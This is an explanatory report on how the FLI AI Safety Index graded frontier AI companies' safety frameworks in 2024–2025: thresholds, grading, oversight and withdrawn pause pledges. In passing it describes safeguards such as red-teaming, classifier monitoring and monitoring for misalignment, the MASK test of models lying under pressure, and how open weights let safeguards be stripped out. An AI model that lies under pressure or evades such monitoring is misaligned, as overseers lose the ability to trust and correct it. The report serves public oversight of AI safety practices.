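# How the FLI AI Safety Index graded AI companies' safety frameworks, 2024–2025

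## What is a safety framework, and how does the Index grade one?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index and invites outside experts to award the grades. The first edition came out on 11 December 2024, followed by the Summer 2025 edition on 17 July 2025 and the Winter 2025 edition in early December 2025. In each edition, the experts grade every company in six domains. One of these, Safety Frameworks, covers the policies in which companies state which AI capabilities would be dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do when they find them.

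In *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), its summary of the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) justifies the Index by arguing that competitive pressure can push companies into a race to the bottom and that regular public review by experts can improve their incentives. On the web page for the same edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, concluded from the results that self-regulation was not working and that only legally binding standards would be enough. FLI, which picks the reviewers and compiles their evidence, therefore has a declared view of what should follow from poor grades.

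### What a framework contains

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the purpose of safety frameworks as keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI at an acceptable level. Most frameworks use if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024, one of the three frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers graded in the first edition of the Index. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presented it in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a more flexible version of an existing commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The details below come from the summary that FLI gave its reviewers and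 reprinted in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*.

Anthropic made firm commitments in two risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that does AI research on its own. It also promised to test for cyberattack capabilities but didn't commit in advance to any particular safeguard. It was still looking into persuasion.

Each of the two main domains has a threshold, the level of capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. A model crosses the weapons threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use such a weapon, compared with what they could do using 2023's online resources, with funding and up to a year. A model crosses the research threshold if it can fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it speeds up the whole field enough to make two years' average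 growth in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) happen in one. Anthropic put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so the second test requires growth of about 35 × 35, or more than a thousandfold, in a year.

Thresholds are of little use unless companies check whether their models have reached them. Anthropic committed to running a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, every six months, or whenever its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordered one. Staff first map the most likely routes to a catastrophe. They then test a version of the model without its safety training, using expert prompting, extra training and added software to draw out whatever it can do. They test this way because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a well-funded attacker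 may find a way to make it do so.

Under the decision rule, Anthropic's staff must write a report making the case that the model has not reached the threshold, and must ask experts inside and outside the company to comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of the board) before they proceed. If staff cannot make the case, the model has to move from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), Anthropic's ordinary set of safeguards, to the stricter ASL-3. In late 2024 all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2.

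ASL-3 covers misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Against misuse, Anthropic must withstand persistent attempts to extract the dangerous capability, through layered defences, monitoring, trial attacks by testers and quick repairs. Against theft, it must be well protected from most attackers, but state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company are out of scope. Anthropic may deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities are far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and a follow-up assessment has confirmed that the model needs nothing stricter. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2025 and graded by the panel in Winter 2025, keeps this rule.

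If a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, a conditional pause commits the company to stop developing or deploying it until they are. Anthropic's version is more gradual. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may first approve simpler stopgaps that give equivalent protection, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If the stopgaps fall short, which Anthropic considered very unlikely, the company must take stronger steps, such as withdrawing the model from use or deleting the weights. It must also restrict the training of more powerful models for as long as it lacks ASL-3 security.

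Anthropic also adopted measures to hold itself to these commitments. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company rehearses emergencies. It promised to publish summaries of its assessments, to notify the US government if a model needs ASL-3, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

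OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had similar components but different rules. Under its then-current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop one further only if the risk was high or below. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, if safeguards lagged behind, Google DeepMind would either pause deployment or development or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. OpenAI intended to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase.

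Later frameworks vary more. METR, a nonprofit that researches and tests dangerous AI capabilities, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds and eleven whose policies cover the security of model weights. METR also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks.

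Most of these documents exist because AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards at high levels of risk, and conditions under which they would pause development if they could not manage the risk. They also promised to enforce these rules through internal governance and to be open about their safety practices. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All six companies in the first Index had signed, but FLI published that edition two months before the deadline, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a framework. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and that many of the measures in them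 are voluntary.

### From evidence to letter grades

FLI's staff first gather the evidence. For the 2024 edition, they collected policies, research papers, news reports and test results from May to November, and sent the companies a questionnaire with 85 questions. In 2025 they cut it to 34 questions, mostly on topics companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Not every company replied.

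They then arrange the evidence in a grading sheet for each domain. The sheet compares the companies on a list of indicators, each covering a single aspect of the domain, with links to the sources. In 2024 FLI coloured some cells to mark the best and worst performers. For Winter 2025 it added the matching passages of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and notes on Chinese regulation, since Chinese companies rely less on voluntary policies than American ones do. FLI offered both additions as context and told reviewers to use their own judgement.

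The reviewers read the sheets and give each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F, usually with a short justification and some advice. FLI asks them to grade against a fixed scale rather than rank the companies against each other. Reviewers decide how to weight the indicators, so one may fail a framework for vague thresholds while another cares most about who can overrule the chief executive. In 2024 FLI also invited them to use knowledge from outside the sheets. Reviewers can skip subjects outside their expertise. Every domain had at least four graders in 2024, and FLI required at least three in Winter 2025. FLI publishes the averages, and in the 2025 editions it explicitly kept individual grades confidential.

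In the 2024 sheets, FLI told reviewers that it would add a small bonus afterwards for xAI and Zhipu AI because they were smaller companies behind the leaders. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reported that the ranking was the same with or without it.

### What the letters mean

The fixed scale for Safety Frameworks changed between the first edition and the third, for which the grading sheets are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In paraphrase:

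| Grade | 2024 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rigorously guarantees that risk stays socially acceptable; outside enforcement reliably secures compliance | Comprehensive and clear on risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance, with strong accountability |
| B | Protects society with a high degree of confidence; robust outside oversight | Covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps |
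| C | Will probably protect society; outside oversight encourages compliance | Basic; outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | Might protect society, or is still in development and unpublished | Weak; vague on risks and safeguards, with poorly defined governance |
| F | Cannot prevent unacceptable risk, or the company has no plan for a framework | No credible framework |

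In 2024, FLI asked reviewers to predict whether a company's policy would keep the risk from a dangerous model acceptable if it were the only safeguard. In Winter 2025, it asked them how complete and clear the policy was. A reviewer could give a well-organised document a B on the later scale while doubting that it would work, so the same grade means different things in the two editions. An A in 2024 also required that someone outside the company have the power to make it comply. The Winter 2025 definition dropped that requirement.

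The indicators changed as well. The 2024 sheet had eight: risk domains, thresholds, model evaluations, decision making, mitigations (safeguards), conditional pauses, adherence (internal checks on whether a company keeps to its policy) and assurance (external checks on the same). FLI drew this structure from work by METR and by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and colleagues' research group. Alaga and colleagues' own rubric has seven criteria, each graded separately, whereas FLI asked its reviewers for a single overall grade.

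From Summer 2025 FLI used four indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management:

- Risk identification is about how thoroughly a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has yet described.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about whether it has decided how much risk it will accept and turned that into measurable triggers. SaferAI wants these in pairs. If a model scores above a set mark on a weapons test, for instance, its filters must then stop a set share of attacks.
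- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who is responsible, who can object, and what the company tells the public.

In the Winter 2025 sheets, FLI divided the four into 13 sub-headings, six of them under governance. Conditional pauses no longer had a separate heading. Halts to development appear only within other entries, for example as the consequence of reaching Meta's highest threshold. This change is odd because conditions for pausing were among the main promises made at Seoul. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers for the July 2026 edition found that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their conditions for pausing.

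FLI describes SaferAI's part in the Index inconsistently. One passage of the Winter 2025 report credits SaferAI with analyzing the frameworks, but elsewhere FLI says it adopted SaferAI's indicators and left all scoring to its own panel. The second description is more plausible, because SaferAI runs its own rating with a quite different method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI on the same four dimensions, but with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. FLI used the four dimensions without the weights, and its newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) announced SaferAI's ratings separately from the Index.

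### Who grades whom

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | The same, plus DeepSeek | The same, plus Alibaba Cloud |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Framework indicators | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence gathered until | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 |

Zhipu AI appears as Z.ai in the Winter 2025 edition. FLI chose that edition's companies mainly from a public leaderboard of the best-performing models. It kept Meta for one more round because of the company's continued investment, although Meta's models were no longer at the frontier.

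Five reviewers served on all three panels: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, the governance researcher Jessica Newman, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh took part only in 2024. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined in Summer 2025, and Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in Winter 2025.

### The arithmetic

FLI averages letter grades by converting them to numbers on the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. If three reviewers gave a company a C, a C+ and a B-, its domain score would be (2.0 + 2.3 + 2.7) / 3, or 2.33.

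A company's overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores. In 2024, Anthropic scored 2.67 for risk assessment, 2.83 for current harms, 1.67 for safety frameworks, 1.57 for existential safety, 2.42 for governance and 1.63 for transparency. The average is 2.13, a C. A full grade point on safety frameworks therefore changes the overall score by about 0.17. Going from an F to an A+ in that domain would add only 0.72, so readers can infer little about a company's framework from its overall grade.

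FLI then converts the averages back into letters, apparently by rounding down. It calls the grade-point values "grade boundaries", and every letter in the 2024 and Winter 2025 scorecards fits the rule that a company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. In Winter 2025, Anthropic's framework score of 2.65 became a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Google DeepMind's 2.45 also became a C+. For the frameworks, the decimal scores are a better guide than the letters, because companies almost half a grade point apart can get the same letter, while a difference of a few hundredths can be enough to change it.

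## What grades did each company get, and why?

In the first three editions of the Index, no company got higher than a C+ for its safety framework. The table gives each company's domain score, with the letter grade in brackets.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.67 (D+) | 2.15 (C) | 2.65 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 0.90 (D-) | 2.00 (C) | 2.55 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.80 (D-) | 1.50 (D+) | 2.45 (C+) |
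| Meta | 0.35 (F) | 1.50 (D+) | 1.62 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.35 (F) | 1.50 (D+) | 1.50 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.35 (F) | 0 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0 (F) | 0.55 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.55 (F) |

Anthropic came first in every edition, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.77 points in 2024 to 0.10 in Winter 2025. The widest gap was then between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists safety frameworks among the three domains in which the top three companies were furthest ahead of the rest. It attributes this gap to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven testing.

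Most scores rose from one edition to the next, but better frameworks probably account for only part of this. By mid-May 2025, before FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Summer edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the framework versions that the Winter 2025 panel graded. Their scores still rose by 0.50 and 0.55 between the two editions. Reviewers may have given OpenAI some credit for using its framework, since the company had released GPT-5 in the meantime with the safeguards that the framework requires for high-risk models. But the panel, which had two new members, is at least as likely to have graded this domain more generously.

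Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new versions of their safety frameworks between the two editions. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.95 and Meta's by 0.12, while xAI's did not rise. If an unchanged document could gain about half a point, only Google DeepMind clearly benefited from its revision.

### Anthropic

In 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most comprehensive because it gave more detail on how the company would implement it. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they would work. Anthropic still got only a D+ because the panel thought none of the three frameworks was enough to protect the public from unacceptable risk. One expert wanted Anthropic and its rivals to describe catastrophic events more precisely and set clearer thresholds.

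According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), reviewers praised how Anthropic identified and reduced risks. In FLI's press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with progress on outside assessment of their frameworks.

The version of Anthropic's framework graded in Winter 2025 had two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research, which led to ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. For ASL-3, it described the results it wanted but gave no figures for judging whether it had achieved them. Reviewers advised the company to replace loosely defined criteria with numerical thresholds tied to risk, and to provide better evidence that its safeguards work. The framework still covered only the two main risk domains. Anthropic left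 out persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

Some reviewers also thought Anthropic's thresholds were too high, a criticism the Future of Life Institute reports under the Existential Safety domain. Certain safeguards become compulsory only when a model can automate the work of junior researchers. One reviewer called this unrealistic if people are not good enough at eliciting and using AI's capabilities. A model could then have the ability for some time before anyone demonstrated it.

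### OpenAI

OpenAI made its largest gain, from 0.90 to 2.00, after rewriting its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Summer 2025 reviewers singled out its commitment to publish evaluation results, and FLI credited the company with a more robust approach to risk management.

The new version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it opens up new ones. OpenAI quantifies severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but describes the capabilities that could cause it mostly in words. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development.

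These thresholds apply to three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A tracked risk must meet five criteria, including a plausible causal path to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons, along with long-range autonomy, in a separate category for further research.

In Winter 2025, reviewers asked OpenAI to define more clearly when safeguards take effect, to link its thresholds to concrete risks, and to show that it could implement the proposed safeguards. The framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards. OpenAI was more specific when it released GPT-5, which it treated as High for biological and chemical risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, monitored use with automated classifiers in real time, and took action against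 offending accounts.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gained the most between Summer and Winter 2025. Reviewers commended the company for adding harmful manipulation to the types of misuse covered by its new framework, published in September 2025. They also welcomed its inclusion of misalignment, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory work. The company set two levels for a model's ability to reason about how to reach its own goals. It requires automated monitoring at the lower level and was still working out what to do at the higher one.

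Reviewers in both 2025 editions liked Google DeepMind's early-warning system. The company sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so it has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. The Future of Life Institute cites Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of the system working. The model set off the alert for the first critical level of help with cyberattacks without reaching the level itself, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

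The panel's main complaint was again about measurement. It asked for measurable criteria and for cyber thresholds that account for the volume of attacks, since a model could do great damage by making minor attacks much cheaper, even if no single attack became more sophisticated. FLI also noted that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to "early research" without describing a formal method. Any danger that this research missed would have no threshold, although the company promises to keep looking for other risks.

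### Meta

Meta had published a framework by Summer 2025, and reviewers praised its provisions for continuous monitoring and for working out how an attack might unfold. The Winter 2025 panel graded a revised version, dated 14 July 2025.

The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's thresholds as the only outcome-based ones among the companies it graded. Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It traces how each could happen, then tests whether a model could make that possible. It considers only scenarios that are plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and "net new", meaning they add to existing dangers.

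FLI sets out three tiers for Meta's models. Meta may release a model that gives attackers no significant help with any of these scenarios. It withholds a model that would help significantly but could not uniquely enable a catastrophe, and stops development only if a model could uniquely enable at least one complete scenario.

Reviewers thought this approach relatively comprehensive but said Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high. FLI does not give their reasoning in detail, but "uniquely" is a demanding test. If a model cut the time needed to make a weapon from two years to two months, but the attackers could eventually have succeeded without it, Meta could argue that it had not uniquely enabled the attack and keep developing the model.

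Meta also lists possible safeguards, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages, without specifying how well they must work at each tier. This matters more for Meta than for most companies because Meta has published the weights of its leading models. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's protections with further training, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in its Summer 2025 report. In Winter 2025, reviewers advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights.

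### xAI

xAI still had only a draft framework when the Summer 2025 panel graded it, and the Future of Life Institute recommended bringing it up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published a formal version on 20 August 2025. FLI listed this as progress, but the score stayed at 1.50.

xAI relies on numbers far more than the others do. METR names it and the AI company Magic as exceptions among companies whose policies mostly put less weight on quantitative benchmarks. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI set two numerical thresholds:

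- For biological and chemical weapons, its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI tests this on an internal set of harmless and restricted questions, developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- For loss of control, they must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie under pressure.

Anyone with the test results can check whether xAI has met these targets, but it is much harder to tell what meeting them would achieve. The weapons figure measures how often a model refuses, so a highly capable model could pass while still giving away dangerous information. For example, if a model answered 4% of restricted requests and each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the MASK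 target.

FLI found that xAI had not tied either figure to a particular threat or safeguard. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with outside experts to identify five critical steps at which its models should not give substantial help, but it did not combine them into complete scenarios. Reviewers criticised the narrow range of risks and saw no clear connection between the thresholds and release decisions. xAI argued that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found with a particular benchmark, reasoning that could allow the company to release a model that missed its own target.

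### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

The Winter 2025 report gives conflicting grades for Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute writes that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all received failing marks because they had no published framework, but its table gives Z.ai a D-, a grade meant for weak frameworks rather than missing ones.

Reviewers gave Z.ai credit for investing in safety staff. The company told FLI that its safety teams had the equivalent of 20 to 30 full-time technical employees. It also reported a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. FLI's summary of the results describes this policy as a commitment to disclose system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, which appears to be a misreading of "prompt disclosure" in the grading sheet. Z.ai had not published the framework that this domain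 is meant to assess, and it earned its D- partly for arrangements it had described to FLI.

Z.ai's earlier scores also depended on how reviewers treated an unpublished framework. The company scored 0.35 in 2024, when the grading scale allowed a D for a framework still in development. It scored 0 in Summer 2025, after it had missed the publication deadline it accepted at the Seoul summit.

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 0.55 in Winter 2025, so at least one reviewer must have given each of them a grade above F. FLI does not report why, but one possible reason is the guidance on Chinese regulation that it added to the grading sheets. This guidance included a voluntary national standard under which companies assess the likelihood and impact of AI risks, preferably in numbers. However, it covers the rules around these companies, and reviewers could learn little from it about what either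 company would do with a dangerous model.

### Are the thresholds too vague?

Reviewers complained about imprecise thresholds in all three editions. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute concluded that the thresholds were typically qualitative, vague or not tied to measurable risk.

The frameworks' wording largely supports this. Anthropic's 2024 weapons threshold depended on whether a model could *significantly* help people with a basic technical background. Meta withholds a model that gives *significant* help towards a catastrophe. One of Google DeepMind's research thresholds applies when models *substantially* accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. Experts who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a model had crossed any of these thresholds.

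An uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI model. The Future of Life Institute describes one that Anthropic ran with 30 participants over ten hours. They answered harmful questions about biology, some using Claude, some using a version that had not been trained to be harmless, and others using only Google. A trial like this can measure how much a model helps, but someone still has to decide how much help is significant.

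To make such a threshold measurable, a company would have to specify the test, the score that counts as reaching it, and the test conditions, including whether testers remove the model's safety training and how hard they try to draw out its abilities. It would also have to explain why that score corresponds to an unacceptable risk, and leave a margin for error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers much of this, including measurable thresholds, a justification for them and safety margins. SaferAI also wants a measurable target for the matching safeguard.

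None of the frameworks graded in Winter 2025 met this standard. FLI found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly tied its thresholds to particular tests and scores. In Summer 2025, Anthropic was the only company that had run an uplift trial on its leading model. By Winter 2025, FLI reported that no company had run one on the models under review.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more precise than Google DeepMind's, at least on paper. It is crossed when effective compute grows more than a thousandfold in a year. Google DeepMind's threshold also uses past progress as its baseline but doesn't specify how far above that baseline is too far.

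Anthropic's figure would still be difficult to use. Researchers have to estimate how much algorithmic improvements add to effective compute, and companies often keep those algorithms secret. Anthropic would also need to estimate how much of the growth its model caused. If it waited for a full year of data, the acceleration would already have happened, so it would have to rely on a forecast. Anthropic's alternative test, whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher, contains no number but may be easier to check, because the company can give the model that researcher's work.

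In its grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute summarises some reasons the companies gave for avoiding fixed numbers. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It preferred the flexibility of making a reasoned case for each model to relying on tests its board had approved in advance. Google DeepMind similarly cited general levels of security protection because it expected the specific measures to change substantially.

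Flexibility has some merit. Models improve quickly, and a test that separates safe from dangerous models one year may be too easy the next. A company that committed to a poor test might also have to treat a passing score as proof of safety. But flexibility lets the company decide what counts as significant after it has seen the results, when it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. Anthropic could avoid this by fixing the test and the passing score before each round of testing and changing them only between rounds.

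The other reason is that companies keep some details secret. Anthropic has a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shares it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meta withholds the details of how its threat scenarios could be carried out. Both have good reason not to publish instructions for an attack, but they also leave out how much improvement over a search engine would count as significant, which they could publish without revealing any test questions.

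## Could anyone hold the companies to their frameworks, and how did they respond?

The reviewers' other main complaint, in 2024 and again in Winter 2025, was that nobody outside the companies could make them follow their own frameworks, so a company could ignore even a clear threshold. Several experts told the Future of Life Institute in 2024 that, without strong outside review, they couldn't trust a framework even to produce an accurate account of the risks.

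### Who decides

Under OpenAI's framework at the time, a Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence of catastrophic risk and recommended what to do. The chief executive appointed its members in consultation with the board and could disregard its advice. The board could reverse the chief executive's decision, and it received the group's recommendations and monthly risk reports, so it did not have to rely on the chief executive's account. But no outsider could make the board overrule the chief executive, which it might have had to do just before a launch.

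At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions and could approve stopgaps. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute mentions no veto for the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anonymous reports of breaches went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the officer was involved.

Google DeepMind gave itself the most discretion, because it could "implement additional protocols" instead of pausing, as long as those protocols kept any model from reaching a critical level unprotected. FLI found nothing in the framework about how the company would check its own compliance.

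Suppose a company discovered a week before launch that its model had a dangerous capability, and its safeguards were a month behind. OpenAI's chief executive could conclude that the remaining risk was only medium, which would allow the release. Anthropic's two decision-makers could approve a stopgap, and Google DeepMind could order a better test. Any of these decisions might be right, but the people making them would work for a company that wanted to launch. The 2024 panel thought none of the three companies had defined its conditions for pausing well enough. One reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should also be able to trigger a pause.

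A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers were still worried about how much authority senior executives held. OpenAI's leadership made the final decisions on development and deployment, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind named several internal bodies that would review and approve its response to an alert. It was unclear what expertise these bodies had, how they made decisions, or whether any could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta had not defined how it would decide to halt development.

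### Who checks

Independent audits could make up for some of this. In 2024, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its risk ratings, though its Safety Advisory Group, chief executive or board would decide how often. It apparently dropped that promise when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. By Winter 2025, Anthropic was the only American or British company that the Future of Life Institute credited with provisions for independent audits. Anthropic's auditors were to check only whether the company followed its procedures, so a reckless decision that followed every step would pass.

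Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged restricting what outside testers may publish before a model's release, so a tester who found that a model had crossed a threshold might be unable to warn the public in time. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Z.ai was the only company that let testers publish their results without censorship, but it had no published framework to compare them against.

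### How the companies responded to the Index

Only xAI and Zhipu AI, neither of which had a framework, gave substantive answers to FLI's questionnaire in 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Companies that didn't engage lost one grade step, only in the domain covering transparency.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether any internal body reviewed decisions to deploy highly capable models, and also asked about an internal audit team. xAI answered the first question "Not E's style", presumably referring to its founder, Elon Musk. To the second, its respondent wrote: "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." So in late 2024 xAI had no formal body that could have held it to a framework, even if it had written one. Zhipu AI answered no to both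 questions and said it was "not convenient to disclose" its board's powers.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cited public documents | Answered | Answered |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Cited public documents | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Cited public documents | No response | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | No response |
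| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No response | No response |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No response | No response |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No response |

Cumming (2025) announced in FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". The phrase can only refer to the total of five, since xAI and Z.ai had both answered a year earlier.

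FLI's president, Max Tegmark, sees the higher turnout as a sign of influence. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so. None of the companies has linked a revision of its framework to the Index in the documents and coverage discussed here, and they had other reasons to revise, including new laws and more capable models.

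The companies said little about their grades in the press coverage. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a report on the Winter 2025 edition carried by Fortune, quotes Tegmark at length but no company. Mistral, a French developer that came last in its first appearance, is the only company to object on the record in Axios' coverage of the July 2026 edition. It said the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

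Mistral's point about concentrated power is close to the reviewers' complaint. But customers who can add controls can also remove them, and a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A developer of open models therefore has more reason than most to say in advance which models it would not release, but Mistral has published no framework.

### What happened to the promises to pause

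In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own. The four cases differ considerably, and Anthropic's is the clearest.

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment, and says it remained in every version up to 2.2, which the Index graded in Winter 2025.

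Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could help well-resourced groups make new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even these groups could not misuse or steal it. Making that case would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to share warnings and policy proposals with governments. It also makes some commitments that apply only if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

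Anthropic (2026) explained in an accompanying announcement that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for example, considers its own highest security level "currently not possible".

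Its central argument is that if one developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the cautious one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, since a pause by one of several close rivals would delay dangerous models much less than a pause by all of them. But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had put ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself, at what it called reasonable cost. The company therefore withdrew its promise before keeping it had become very expensive.

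Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without any outsider's agreement. This is the best evidence for the panel's charge. A company that can rewrite a commitment when it expects the commitment to become burdensome has stated only its current intentions, which may be sincere but give outsiders little to rely on.

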